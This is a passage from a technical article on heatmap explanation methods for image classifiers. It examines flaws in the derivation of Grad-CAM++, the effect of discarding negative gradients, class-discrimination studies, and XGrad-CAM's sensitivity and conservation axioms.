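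With these weights, the large area is 1.8 times as bright as the small one, compared with 7.5 times with Grad-CAM. However, this ratio depends on the size of the gradients, which the example arbitrarily sets to 1. If the gradient at the active positions is $\gamma$, the weight becomes $n\gamma/(2+n\gamma)$.

| Rule | Gradient at active positions | Weights for footprints 15, 4 and 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
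| Grad-CAM | any positive value | proportional to 15, 4 and 2 | 7.5 : 2 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.001 | 0.0074, 0.0020, 0.0010 | 7.5 : 2.0 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1 | 0.43, 0.17, 0.09 | 4.7 : 1.8 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.88, 0.67, 0.50 | 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 100 | 0.999, 0.995, 0.990 | 1.01 : 1.00 : 1 |

With gradients of 0.001, Grad-CAM++ gives almost the same ratio as Grad-CAM, and the small areas fade as before. The correction takes effect only when $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is comparable to 2 or larger. Lerma and Lucas found that this product is usually much smaller in VGG-16.

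The formula's coefficients also depend on a channel's total activation, not on the number of positions where it is active. A channel with an activation of 1 at 15 positions and a channel with an activation of 15 at one position both have a total activation of 15. If their gradients are 1 where they are active, all their coefficients there are 1/17. Their weights are then 15/17 and 1/17, the same 15 to 1 ratio that Grad-CAM gives them.

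### One equation, 100,352 unknowns

Lerma and Lucas found several errors in the derivation. The most basic is that the equation for $Y$ can't determine the pixel coefficients. For a given image, it is one linear equation per class, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 × 196 = 100,352 coefficients to find, so there are infinitely many solutions.

Any set of positive coefficients can be rescaled to satisfy the equation. In the footprint example with gradients of 1, the closed form makes the right-hand side 16.9 times as large as $Y$, so dividing every coefficient by 16.9 makes the equation hold. Equal coefficients also satisfy it after rescaling, and so do the coefficients that give weights of 1, 1 and 1.

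The equation therefore determines only the overall scale of the weights. Rescaling the heatmap removes that scale, so the equation gives no reason to prefer one heatmap to another.

### Coefficients that are not constant

Chattopadhyay and colleagues have too few equations to determine the coefficients, so they differentiate the equation they have. This would be valid if the equation held for all nearby activations, not just those the image produces. But the coefficients would then generally vary with the activations, so the result should include their derivatives. The derivation omits these derivatives because it treats the coefficients as constants.

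Lerma and Lucas illustrate the mistake with the equation $\alpha x = x^2$. The solution is $\alpha = x$. Someone who differentiates both sides as if $\alpha$ were a constant gets $\alpha = 2x$, which is wrong. Differentiating correctly gives

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dx}\,x + \alpha = 2x,$$

which is true but harder to solve than the original equation.

The simplest check of the coefficient formula uses a network with one channel and one position. The starting equation is then $Y = \alpha\,Y'A$, where $Y'$ is the derivative of $Y$, so the correct coefficient is $Y/(Y'A)$.

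| Score | Correct coefficient | Grad-CAM++ formula |
|---|---|---|
| $Y = A^3$ | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |
| $Y = A$ | $1$ | $0/0$ |
| $Y = \exp(A)$ | $1/A$ | $1/(2+A)$ |

The formula gives the correct coefficient for $Y = A^3$, where that coefficient is a constant. It is undefined for $Y = A$, the linear case on which CAM is based. For the exponential, which Grad-CAM++ uses in practice, the formula wrongly adds 2 to the denominator, so an activation of 3 gives a coefficient of 1/5 instead of 1/3.

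The same 2 separates the coefficients $1/n$ that would solve the footprint example from the $1/(n+2)$ that the closed form gives.

### Missing terms

Even if the coefficients were constants, the first differentiation would still be wrong. Changing one activation can alter the gradient at every other position and in every other channel. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the effect on the gradient at the same position. In an appendix, Lerma and Lucas give the correct result for constant coefficients:

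$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + \sum_l T_l \sum_{a,b} \alpha^l_{ab}\,\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}\,\partial A^l_{ab}}.$$

The last sum runs over every position in every channel $l$, which gives 100,352 terms for VGG-16. The published derivation keeps only one of these terms.

The exponential makes the missing terms too large to ignore. With $Y = \exp(S^c)$ in a ReLU network, the mixed derivative is $Y$ times the product of the two gradients, so it is about as large as the second derivative that Grad-CAM++ keeps whenever the two gradients are similar in size. In the footprint example, again with gradients of 1, the term that Grad-CAM++ keeps for an active position in the largest channel is $0.88\,Y$, while the full sum is $16.9\,Y$.

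With the missing terms restored, the second differentiation no longer isolates a single coefficient. The neat formula exists only because they are absent.

### Added linear terms

The final formula for the coefficients depends on $Y$ only through its second and third derivatives. Lerma and Lucas point out that adding any linear function of the activations to $Y$ leaves these derivatives, and therefore the coefficients, unchanged. But it changes $Y$ and its gradients, so the same coefficients can't generally solve both the original equation and the new one.

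If $Y = A^3 + 5A$ instead of $A^3$ in the one-position case, then at an activation of 1 the score is 6 and its derivative is 8. The correct coefficient rises from 1/3 to 3/4, but the formula still gives 1/3. This is a serious defect for a method based on CAM, where the whole score is linear in the activations.

### Why exp(S) and not exp(2S)?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues choose the exponential because it is smooth. But $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$, and Lerma and Lucas show that it leads to a different coefficient:

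$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\,g^k_{ij}\,T_k}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 100$ in the footprint example gives the same ratios as gradients of 100, so the areas become almost equally bright. Setting it to 0.001 brings back Grad-CAM's ratios. The strength of the footprint correction therefore depends on a free choice of $\lambda$, and the derivation gives no reason to choose 1.

A better defense of $\lambda = 1$ than smoothness is that the softmax also uses $\exp(S^c)$, so $Y$ is the class's probability before normalization. However, this choice ties the heatmap to the scale of the class scores. Doubling every class score has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so it can change a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, even though it never changes which class scores highest or what a Grad-CAM heatmap looks like.

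A very large $\lambda$ isn't a solution either. As $\lambda$ grows, the channel weights approach, up to a common factor,

$$\frac{\text{number of positions with a positive gradient}}{T_k}.$$

In the footprint example, this weight is 1 for every channel, as intended. But the weight no longer depends on the size of the gradients, so a channel that barely affects the class score counts as much as one that dominates it. The example's original coefficients had the same problem.

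### When the denominator approaches zero

Lerma and Lucas also object that nothing keeps $2 + g^k_{ij}T_k$ away from zero, so a coefficient can become enormous. They see no reason to treat a position as extremely important just because $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is near −2.

In most convolutional networks this does less damage than it seems to. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so neither is $T_k$, and its product with the gradient can be near −2 only if the gradient is negative. Grad-CAM++ applies a ReLU to the gradient before multiplying it by the coefficient, so the huge coefficient is multiplied by zero. Where the gradient is positive, the coefficient always lies between 0 and 1/2.

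That protection disappears if the activations can be negative, as they can in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on eight networks by measuring how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, a transformer in which every patch can influence every other, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 and Grad-CAM scored 1.94, where lower means more stable.

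Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to the second and third derivatives in the denominator, which they expect to cancel when all the patches interact. But they ran their main tests with the pytorch-grad-cam library, whose version of Grad-CAM++ computes the closed form, which doesn't contain those derivatives. A negative $T_k$ combined with a positive gradient may be a simpler explanation. The step that produced the closed form also fails for a transformer, because the class score is not piecewise linear in the activations, so the closed form no longer equals even the formula with second and third derivatives.

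### What remains of the derivation

Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these objections. Their undated conference poster gives the same two differentiations and the same formula, without the missing terms. A reply would be unlikely to fix the argument as it stands, because anyone can check the algebra behind the objections about constant coefficients and missing terms.

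Grad-CAM++ may produce good heatmaps even if these objections to its derivation are right. Its coefficient shrinks as $g^k_{ij}T_k$ grows, which is a plausible way to limit the influence of channels with large footprints. But many other rules could do the same, so without a sound derivation, tests are needed to show whether this one is better. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* makes a similar criticism of CAM methods in general, saying that they rely on heuristics and lack a solid theoretical framework.

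The derivation starts from CAM's equation, so one might at least expect Grad-CAM++ to reproduce CAM on a GAP network. It doesn't. The gradient there is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position. If $w^c_k$ is positive and $F^k$ is the channel's average activation, the closed form gives

$$w_k = \frac{w^c_k}{2 + w^c_k F^k}.$$

The product $w^c_k F^k$ is the channel's contribution to the class score, so Grad-CAM++ reduces the weights of the largest contributors most. In the earlier example, CAM gave the face channel a weight of 2 and the fur channel a weight of 1, and both average activations were 1. Grad-CAM++ gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/3, so the face channel counts 1.5 times as much as the fur channel instead of twice. A channel with a negative CAM weight gets a weight of zero.

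### Is Grad-CAM a special case?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe Grad-CAM++ as "(loosely)" a generalization of Grad-CAM, because setting every pixel coefficient to $1/Z$ supposedly turns one into the other. The definition of the weight then becomes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\!\left(g^k_{ij}\right),$$

if $Y$ is the class score. This is not Grad-CAM but positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which sets negative gradients to zero before averaging. Lerma and Lucas call it Grad-CAM+, and they found that some software uses it under the name Grad-CAM.

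The two rules agree only if a channel has no negative gradients. For the face channel, with gradients of 4, −2, −1 and −1, Grad-CAM's weight is zero because the gradients cancel. With all four coefficients set to 1/4, Grad-CAM++ gives it a weight of 1. If the negative gradients outweigh the positive ones, Grad-CAM's weight is negative, and Grad-CAM++ can't reproduce it with any non-negative coefficients.

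The closed form also approaches positive-gradient Grad-CAM when $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is small, because every coefficient at a position with a positive gradient is then close to 1/2.

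## What does Grad-CAM++ change once it is computed?

The pixel coefficient in Grad-CAM++ is $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}T_k)$, where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is the gradient times the channel's total activation. When this product is small compared with 2, the coefficient is nearly constant and Grad-CAM++ differs little from positive-gradient Grad-CAM. Its practical effect therefore depends on how large the product is in real networks.

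### The measured coefficients

Lerma and Lucas computed the coefficients for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For one image, most values of $g^k_{ij}T_k$ lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding outliers and positions where the gradient was zero. The pattern was the same for other images. Over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the coefficients also clustered around 1/2.

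Coefficients above 1/2 don't affect the heatmap, because they belong to negative gradients, which Grad-CAM++ discards. In the sample image, that leaves coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.50, which differ by only 4%.

In the footprint example, Grad-CAM++ hardly corrects for footprint when the gradient at the active positions is 0.01. The channels with footprints of 15, 4 and 2 then have products of 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, all within the range that Lerma and Lucas measured. Grad-CAM++ gives these channels weights in the ratio 7.05 : 1.98 : 1, while Grad-CAM gives 7.5 : 2 : 1.

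For small products, the weight is approximately

$$w_k \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}) - \frac{T_k}{4}\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})^2.$$

The first term is positive-gradient Grad-CAM up to a constant. The second lowers the weight of channels with a large total activation. It also lowers the weight of channels whose positive gradients are concentrated at a few positions, because squaring makes large values count for more. This is odd because the method is meant to raise the weight of channels that matter at only a few positions.

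Among positions with positive gradients, the outliers have the largest $g^k_{ij}T_k$, so their coefficients shrink the most. For example, a product of 2 gives a coefficient of 1/4. These positions also tend to have large gradients, so they can affect the weight more than their number suggests.

The most extreme coefficients were −83.78 and 42.94 in the sample image, and −1,398,101 and 559,241 over the 10,000 images. They arise where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is almost exactly −2, which makes the denominator nearly zero. The last two values match $-2^{23}/6$ and $2^{23}/15$, as expected if the denominators were a few rounding steps from zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Their exact size therefore probably reflects rounding more than anything in the images.

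Lerma and Lucas rightly call the calculation numerically unstable, but in VGG-16 the huge coefficients it produces never affect the heatmap, because they correspond to negative gradients, which Grad-CAM++ sets to zero.

### Three methods on 4,219 images

Nearly constant coefficients should produce nearly identical heatmaps. To test this, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its rescaled heatmap, which darkens the regions the method scores as less important, and fed the result back to VGG-16. They then divided the probability of the correct class under one method by its probability under another. A ratio above 1 means the first method's heatmap preserved more of the information the network uses to identify the correct class.

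They averaged these ratios with a geometric mean. If one method's probability is twice the other's on one image and half the other's on another, the geometric mean is 1, as it should be. The arithmetic mean would be 1.25, whichever method was in the numerator.

They used only the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which VGG-16 gave the correct class a probability above 0.5, to keep the network's mistakes out of the comparison. They ran each comparison twice, once with gradients of the class score and once with gradients of the softmax probability. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across images of the natural logarithm of the ratio.

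| Comparison | Ratio, class score | Spread | Ratio, softmax | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ to Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.68 |
| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM++ to positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

Most of Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative gradients. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this step accounts for about 70% of the gain with class-score gradients and over 90% with softmax gradients.

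Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ is practically equivalent to positive-gradient Grad-CAM. That conclusion fits the softmax results better than the class-score results. With 4,219 images, the standard error of the average log ratio is about 0.006, so a 6% advantage is unlikely to be chance. The log ratios also vary fairly widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. One standard deviation either side of the average covers ratios from 0.70 to 1.60, so the two heatmaps can differ noticeably on individual images.

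There is a simple reason why the two methods agree more closely with softmax gradients. If $\bar g^{\,\text{other}}$ is the average gradient of the other classes' scores, weighted by their probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P^c(1-P^c)\left(g^k_{ij} - \bar g^{\,\text{other}}\right).$$

When the network gives the class a probability of 0.99, the factor in front is about 0.01. Putting these gradients into the same closed form shrinks the products in the denominator by a factor of around 100 and moves the coefficients even closer to 1/2. So for confident predictions, software that uses softmax gradients in the closed form computes something very close to positive-gradient Grad-CAM.

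Their evidence comes from one network and one set of images, and they call for tests on others. There is some reason to expect a similar result on GAP networks, where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ equals the channel's contribution to the class score. If a score of 20 were spread evenly over ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels, each product would be about 0.01. A few dominant channels could still have much larger products.

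The meaning of the ratios against Grad-CAM also depends on whether masking an image is a fair test. A brighter, broader heatmap leaves more of the image visible, which can raise the probability by itself. This matters less for the comparison between Grad-CAM++ and positive-gradient Grad-CAM because, as Lerma and Lucas point out, similar heatmaps produce similar masked images even if the test is a poor measure of quality.

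### Restoring the negative gradients

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already tested whether the positive gradients matter by removing the ReLU from the Grad-CAM++ weight, so that negative gradients counted too. They computed heatmaps for 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 with a VGG-16 trained further on that dataset. Their main measure, the average drop, is the average percentage by which the network's confidence falls when its input is the image multiplied by the heatmap instead of the full image. An increase in confidence counts as a drop of zero, and a lower average drop is better.

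With the negative gradients restored, the network's confidence dropped by 32.43% on average, compared with 28.54% for Grad-CAM and 19.53% for ordinary Grad-CAM++. This version preserved more confidence than Grad-CAM on only 26.09% of the images. It raised confidence slightly less often, on 19.12% of images compared with 21.43% for Grad-CAM.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this comparison as support for using only positive gradients, and Lerma and Lucas cite it for the same purpose. It suggests that positive gradients are necessary for the improvement, and Lerma and Lucas's own comparison suggests that they are sufficient.

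But the test changes more than the sign. If every coefficient were exactly 1/2, restoring the negative gradients would give each channel the weight

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij},$$

which is Grad-CAM's weight times $Z/2$. The heatmap would be identical to Grad-CAM's, and the two methods would tie on every image. Since Grad-CAM won on about three-quarters of them, the coefficients must have made the difference.

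The coefficient is 1/3 where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is 1 and 1 where it is −1, so the negative gradient counts three times as much as a positive gradient of the same size. Where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is below −2, the coefficient itself is negative, so a strongly negative gradient, which is evidence against the class, *raises* the channel's weight.

The extreme coefficients also become a problem, because no ReLU removes them. In the sample image of Lerma and Lucas, one coefficient is −83.78. Its product with the negative gradient is about 3,500 times as large as the contribution from a position in the same channel where $g^k_{ij}T_k$ is 0.1, so a single position like this could determine the weight of the whole channel.

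The experiment therefore shows that the closed form works badly with negative gradients, not that negative gradients are harmful in themselves. Comparing Grad-CAM with positive-gradient Grad-CAM isolates the effect of negative gradients much better, because the two methods differ only in the ReLU on the gradients.

### Grad-CAM's own variants

A year before Grad-CAM++, Selvaraju and colleagues tried several changes to Grad-CAM, some of which also alter or discard gradient signs. The table gives the top-1 localization error on ImageNet, using one crop per image.

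| Version | What changes | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Nothing | 59.65% |
| No final ReLU | Negative positions stay in the heatmap | 74.98% |
| Absolute gradients | Every gradient loses its sign before averaging | 58.19% |
| Max pooling | The largest gradient replaces the average | 59.96% |
| Deconvolution ReLU | The backward pass through a ReLU keeps positive gradients, whether or not the ReLU was on | 83.95% |
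| Guided ReLU | The backward pass keeps positive gradients, but only where the ReLU was on | 59.14% |

The deconvolution and guided versions clip negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back from the class score, rather than simply at the target layer, so the layer weights can make the gradients negative again afterwards. Both versions block negative gradients, yet their errors differ by nearly 25 percentage points. The deconvolution version also sends gradients through ReLUs that were inactive for the image, along paths that contributed nothing to the score. Its very high error probably comes from this rather than from the clipping.

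Absolute gradients gave the lowest error, 1.46 points below Grad-CAM. This is strange if the sign of a gradient carries useful information. When a channel's gradients are all −1, raising its activation at any position lowers the class score. Grad-CAM gives this channel a weight of −1 and positive-gradient Grad-CAM gives it zero, but absolute gradients give it +1, the same weight as a channel whose gradients are all +1.

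Selvaraju and colleagues didn't adopt this version. They thought the heatmaps looked slightly worse. They also pointed out that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test can't fully measure whether a heatmap separates classes. And they found that guided ReLU made Grad-CAM less class-discriminative, even though it lowered the localization error by half a point.

Later tests gave broadly similar results. *Abs-CAM* (2022), which turns negative gradients into positive ones, used the pointing game, where a heatmap scores a hit if the point chosen from it falls inside the object's box. On 300 images, the initial version of Abs-CAM scored 0.601, Grad-CAM 0.589 and Grad-CAM++ 0.576. These gaps are only a few images each, so they show little more than that the methods don't differ greatly.

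*Beyond Softmax* (2025) sets negative channel weights to zero but does not change the gradients. It adds a second output branch to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 that scores each class separately with a sigmoid function, and it builds heatmaps from that branch. On ImageNet, removing the negative weights generally improved localization for both CAM and Grad-CAM. The exception was Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, where two of the three localization measures fell slightly and the third rose.

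All these tests measure how well a heatmap matches an object's location, mostly in images with one main object. A heatmap can score well by covering the foreground, whatever class it is supposed to explain.

### A cat and a dog

The sign matters when an image contains two classes. Suppose a cat is on the left and a dog is on the right, and each feature map has only these two positions. The target layer has three channels, and we want the heatmap for "cat". Each channel's gradients are the same at both positions, so averaging them loses no information.

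| Channel | Activations (left, right) | Weight for "cat" | Contribution to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Cat ears | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| Dog muzzle | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −1) |

Grad-CAM adds the three contributions and gets (1.5, 0). The fur channel would highlight both animals, but the muzzle channel cancels it on the dog.

Without the negative channel, the map is (1.5, 1), so the dog is two-thirds as bright as the cat. Using absolute gradients would give the muzzle channel a weight of +1. The map would then be (1.5, 2), and the heatmap for "cat" would be brightest on the dog.

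Without the dog, all three rules would give (1.5, 0), because the fur channel would be active only on the left and the muzzle channel wouldn't be active at all. We can't use such an image to tell which rule separates cats from dogs.

Positive-gradient Grad-CAM can do worse than removing the negative channels, because it clips each gradient before averaging. Suppose the muzzle channel's gradients were 0.5 on the left and −2.5 on the right. Their average is still −1, so Grad-CAM's map doesn't change. Clipping turns the gradients into 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The channel now gets a positive weight even though its average gradient for "cat" is negative, and the positive-gradient map becomes (1.5, 1.25).

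Grad-CAM++ behaves in much the same way when its coefficients are near 1/2. If the activations are non-negative, it never gives a channel a negative weight, whatever the coefficients are. The weighted sum then can't be negative either, so **the final ReLU has no effect in Grad-CAM++**. A position has a positive value in the heatmap if any channel with a positive weight is active there.

Dropping the negative channels can also help. In an invented example, the image shows only a cat, with its face at one position and its body at the other. The fur channel is active at both positions, the ear channel is active only on the face, and the muzzle channel, which has a negative weight, responds weakly to the face, with an activation of 0.75. Grad-CAM's map is (0.75, 1), which makes the face darker than the body. Without the muzzle channel the map is (1.5, 1), which covers the cat better. This could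 be why positive gradients do well on images with one object, although the example only shows that it is possible.

*FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat to which VGG-16 assigns 97.12% for "dog" and 0.68% for "cat". Grad-CAM still produces distinct heatmaps for the two classes. Score-CAM, which sets the weights by measuring how the network's output changes when it is given masked images, separates the classes less well. Li and colleagues suggest that for a class with such a low score, these changes may be too small to distinguish the channels.

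The use of gradients for the chosen class can't fully explain Grad-CAM's success, since Grad-CAM++ starts from gradients for the same class. In the example, the fur channel supports both animals, and the negative weight on the dog-muzzle channel keeps the dog out of the map for "cat".

### Which class do people see?

Fu and colleagues tested class discrimination directly in their work on XGrad-CAM. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and chose 100 validation images with exactly two classes. Each method produced one visualization per class for each image. Five people then chose which class a visualization highlighted. They could also answer "both" or "none", but these answers counted as wrong.

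| Method | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | about 0.709 |
| XGrad-CAM | about 0.702 |
| Ablation-CAM | about 0.700 |
| Grad-CAM++ | about 0.308 |

If the four options were the two classes, "both" and "none", random answers would score 0.25, not far below Grad-CAM++.

Although the study is small, the difference of 0.40 between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is large. It would be about six standard errors even under the very conservative assumption that the 100 images provide only 100 independent observations for each method. The other three methods score too close together to rank. If all five people judged both visualizations of every image, each score is based on 1,000 answers, and Grad-CAM leads XGrad-CAM by seven answers.

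Even with more participants, the design would leave some doubt, because people saw guided heatmaps rather than plain ones. A guided heatmap is the plain heatmap multiplied by a detailed picture of pixel-level gradients, computed with the guided ReLU. That picture shows the outlines of objects but separates classes poorly by itself. In an earlier study by Selvaraju and colleagues, crowd workers asked to name the highlighted class were right 44.44% of the time with the picture alone and 61.23% of the time with guided Grad-CAM.

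Fu and colleagues argue that a guided version is exactly as class-discriminative as the heatmap it is made from, and that the extra detail helps people answer. They illustrate this with several XGrad-CAM examples. For Grad-CAM++ the two versions may not be equivalent. In the map (1.5, 1), the dog is two-thirds as bright as the cat, and someone looking at the plain heatmap might well answer "cat". In the guided version, the dog is still recognisable at that brightness, so "both" is a natural answer.

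A score of 0.308 therefore suggests that Grad-CAM++ often leaves the other class visible, not that people usually picked the wrong animal. It doesn't support the paper's flat statement that Grad-CAM++ "is not class-discriminative", if that means its heatmaps ignore the class.

The study doesn't isolate the cause either, because it didn't include positive-gradient Grad-CAM. The measured coefficients make the missing negative gradients the most likely explanation, and the example shows how they would produce this result. Showing people all three of Lerma and Lucas's heatmaps for two-class images would identify the cause with fairly little effort.

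In the same paper, Fu and colleagues masked the regions of ImageNet images that the heatmaps highlighted most and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. Grad-CAM++ came out slightly ahead. They note that this test can't detect poor class discrimination, because the images usually contain one class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues left closer study of images with several classes to future work.

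### Is highlighting the dog a mistake?

A defender of Grad-CAM++ could argue that the dog belongs in the heatmap for "cat". In the example, the dog's fur raises the cat score by 1 and its muzzle lowers it by 1. Grad-CAM shows the net effect, which is zero. Without the negative channel, the map shows only the evidence for "cat", which includes the dog's fur.

The net effect and the supporting evidence are both reasonable to display, but they suit different questions. Someone who asks why the network scored "cat" above "dog" probably wants the net effect, while the supporting evidence would be more useful for checking whether the network relies on fur.

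Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found that this ambiguity also affects automated tests. They placed four images of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only images that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. A method's score is the share of the sum of the heatmap's positive values that falls in the correct cell. The example maps (1.5, 0), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 2) would score 100%, 60% and 43%.

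With 2,000 heatmaps per method, the test is much larger than a study with five people, and nobody has to judge what a picture shows. But some of the grids contained two breeds of dog, and features of one dog influenced the network's score for the other. A heatmap that highlighted both dogs lost points, even though it may have described the network correctly.

To remove the ambiguity, Rao and colleagues gave each image in the grid its own classifier, so that the other three images couldn't affect its score. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Any brightness in the second corner is then definitely an error. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ made this error, as did the other methods tested that give each channel a single weight. No choice of channel weights can separate two dogs that activate the same channels equally, though a negative weight on a muzzle channel can separate a dog from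 a cat.

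## How does XGrad-CAM derive weights from two axioms?

XGrad-CAM averages a channel's gradients, counting each one in proportion to the activation at its position:

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\,g^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}.$$

Fu and colleagues derive this rule from two properties that they think a heatmap ought to have, which they call axioms.

### Sensitivity and conservation

Both axioms concern a channel's total in the heatmap before the final ReLU. This total is $w_k T_k$, where $T_k$ is again the channel's total activation. Let $S^c_{\setminus k}$ be the class score that remains after setting every activation in channel $k$ to zero. Sensitivity requires, for every channel,

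$$S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} = w_k T_k.$$

If zeroing the face channel lowers the score for "dog" from 11 to 1, the face channel's part of the heatmap must add up to 10. Conservation requires the whole heatmap to add up to the class score:

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k T_k.$$

Sensitivity is based on the intuition that a channel matters if removing it lowers the score a lot. Fu and colleagues add conservation so that the feature maps, rather than some unexplained factor, account for most of the score.

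In general, no set of weights satisfies both axioms, so Fu and colleagues look for weights that minimize the sum of the violations:

$$\phi(w) = \sum_k \left|S^c - S^c_{\setminus k} - w_k T_k\right| + \left|S^c - \sum_k w_k T_k\right|.$$

Sensitivity alone determines the weight of every active channel, which is the drop in the score divided by $T_k$. Ablation-CAM uses this rule, which also minimizes the full objective, $\phi$. By the triangle inequality, $\phi$ can't be smaller than the gap between the class score and the sum of all the drops, and Ablation-CAM's weights give exactly that gap. XGrad-CAM is therefore a fast approximation to the exact solution that Ablation-CAM computes. Ablation-CAM is slower because it has to rerun the network for every channel. In Fu and colleagues' timings on VGG-16, it took 0.735 seconds per image, compared with 0.021 for XGrad-CAM.

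The objective can also have many equally good solutions. Suppose two channels have one position each, with activations of 1 and 3, and the class score is the smaller activation. The score is 1, and zeroing either channel lowers it to 0. The two drops of 1 add up to 2, twice the score.

| Totals for the two channels | Sensitivity violation | Conservation violation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
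| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three answers minimize the objective. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function and numbers to compare two other methods. Integrated gradients, their own method, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one and gives all the credit to the first channel. A method from the economics of cost sharing splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

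### A weaker axiom with the same name

Fu and colleagues credit the sensitivity axiom to Sundararajan and colleagues, but the original version is much weaker. It only requires that if an input and a baseline, such as a black image, differ in one feature and produce different network outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.

In the face-channel example, the score falls from 11 to 1. A total of 0.001 or −5 would satisfy the original axiom, but Fu and colleagues' version requires the total to equal the drop of 10.

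It also covers a second axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, that a feature the function doesn't depend on must get zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates this axiom as a separate requirement. If the score doesn't depend on a channel, zeroing the channel causes no drop, so the channel's total must be zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines a more closely related property, Sensitivity-n. It holds if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the change in output from removing the whole set. With channels as the features, Fu and colleagues' sensitivity is the case $n = 1$. Conservation is the case where $n$ is the number of channels, provided that the class score is zero when every channel is zero. In VGG-16, the score is generally not zero then,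 because the fully connected layers have biases.

Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and removing one feature at a time, satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature can't describe how features interact, which is why the two-channel example has no perfect answer.

Fu and colleagues list two further axioms that they don't use:

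- **Continuity** requires nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical explanations. They concede that gradient-based CAM methods generally violate it, because gradients in deep networks can change abruptly from one input to the next.
- **Implementation invariance** requires two networks that compute the same function to have the same explanations. They concede that CAM methods violate this too, because the heatmap depends on the choice of layer. Two networks can give the same scores for every image and still have different feature maps.

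Sundararajan and colleagues regard implementation invariance as one of two fundamental axioms, so XGrad-CAM's inventors make a substantial concession when they say the method lacks it. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, give the correct formula for XGrad-CAM but list its axioms as sensitivity, implementation invariance and "graduality". Their list omits conservation and includes the property that the inventors disclaim. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) names the two axioms correctly.

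### The class score of a ReLU network

To get from the axioms to a formula with gradients, Fu and colleagues prove an identity for networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, with pooling layers also allowed:

$$S^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon.$$

The class score is the sum of gradient times activation over the target layer, plus a term $\varepsilon$ that comes from the biases of later layers.

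The proof starts with two neighbouring layers. Let $u_i$ be the values in one layer and $v_j$ the values in the next. Then

$$v_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial u_i}\,u_i + b_j.$$

In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the derivatives are the layer's weights and $b_j$ is its bias. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs 0, so the equation holds with $b_j = 0$. The same is true of max pooling, where the largest input has a derivative of 1 and the others have 0.

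Now work backwards from the class score. Suppose the identity holds at the later layer, so that

$$S^c = \sum_j \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial v_j}\,v_j + E,$$

where $E$ contains the bias terms from the layers after it. At the very top this is trivial, because the only value is the class score itself and $E$ is zero. Substituting the equation for $v_j$ gives

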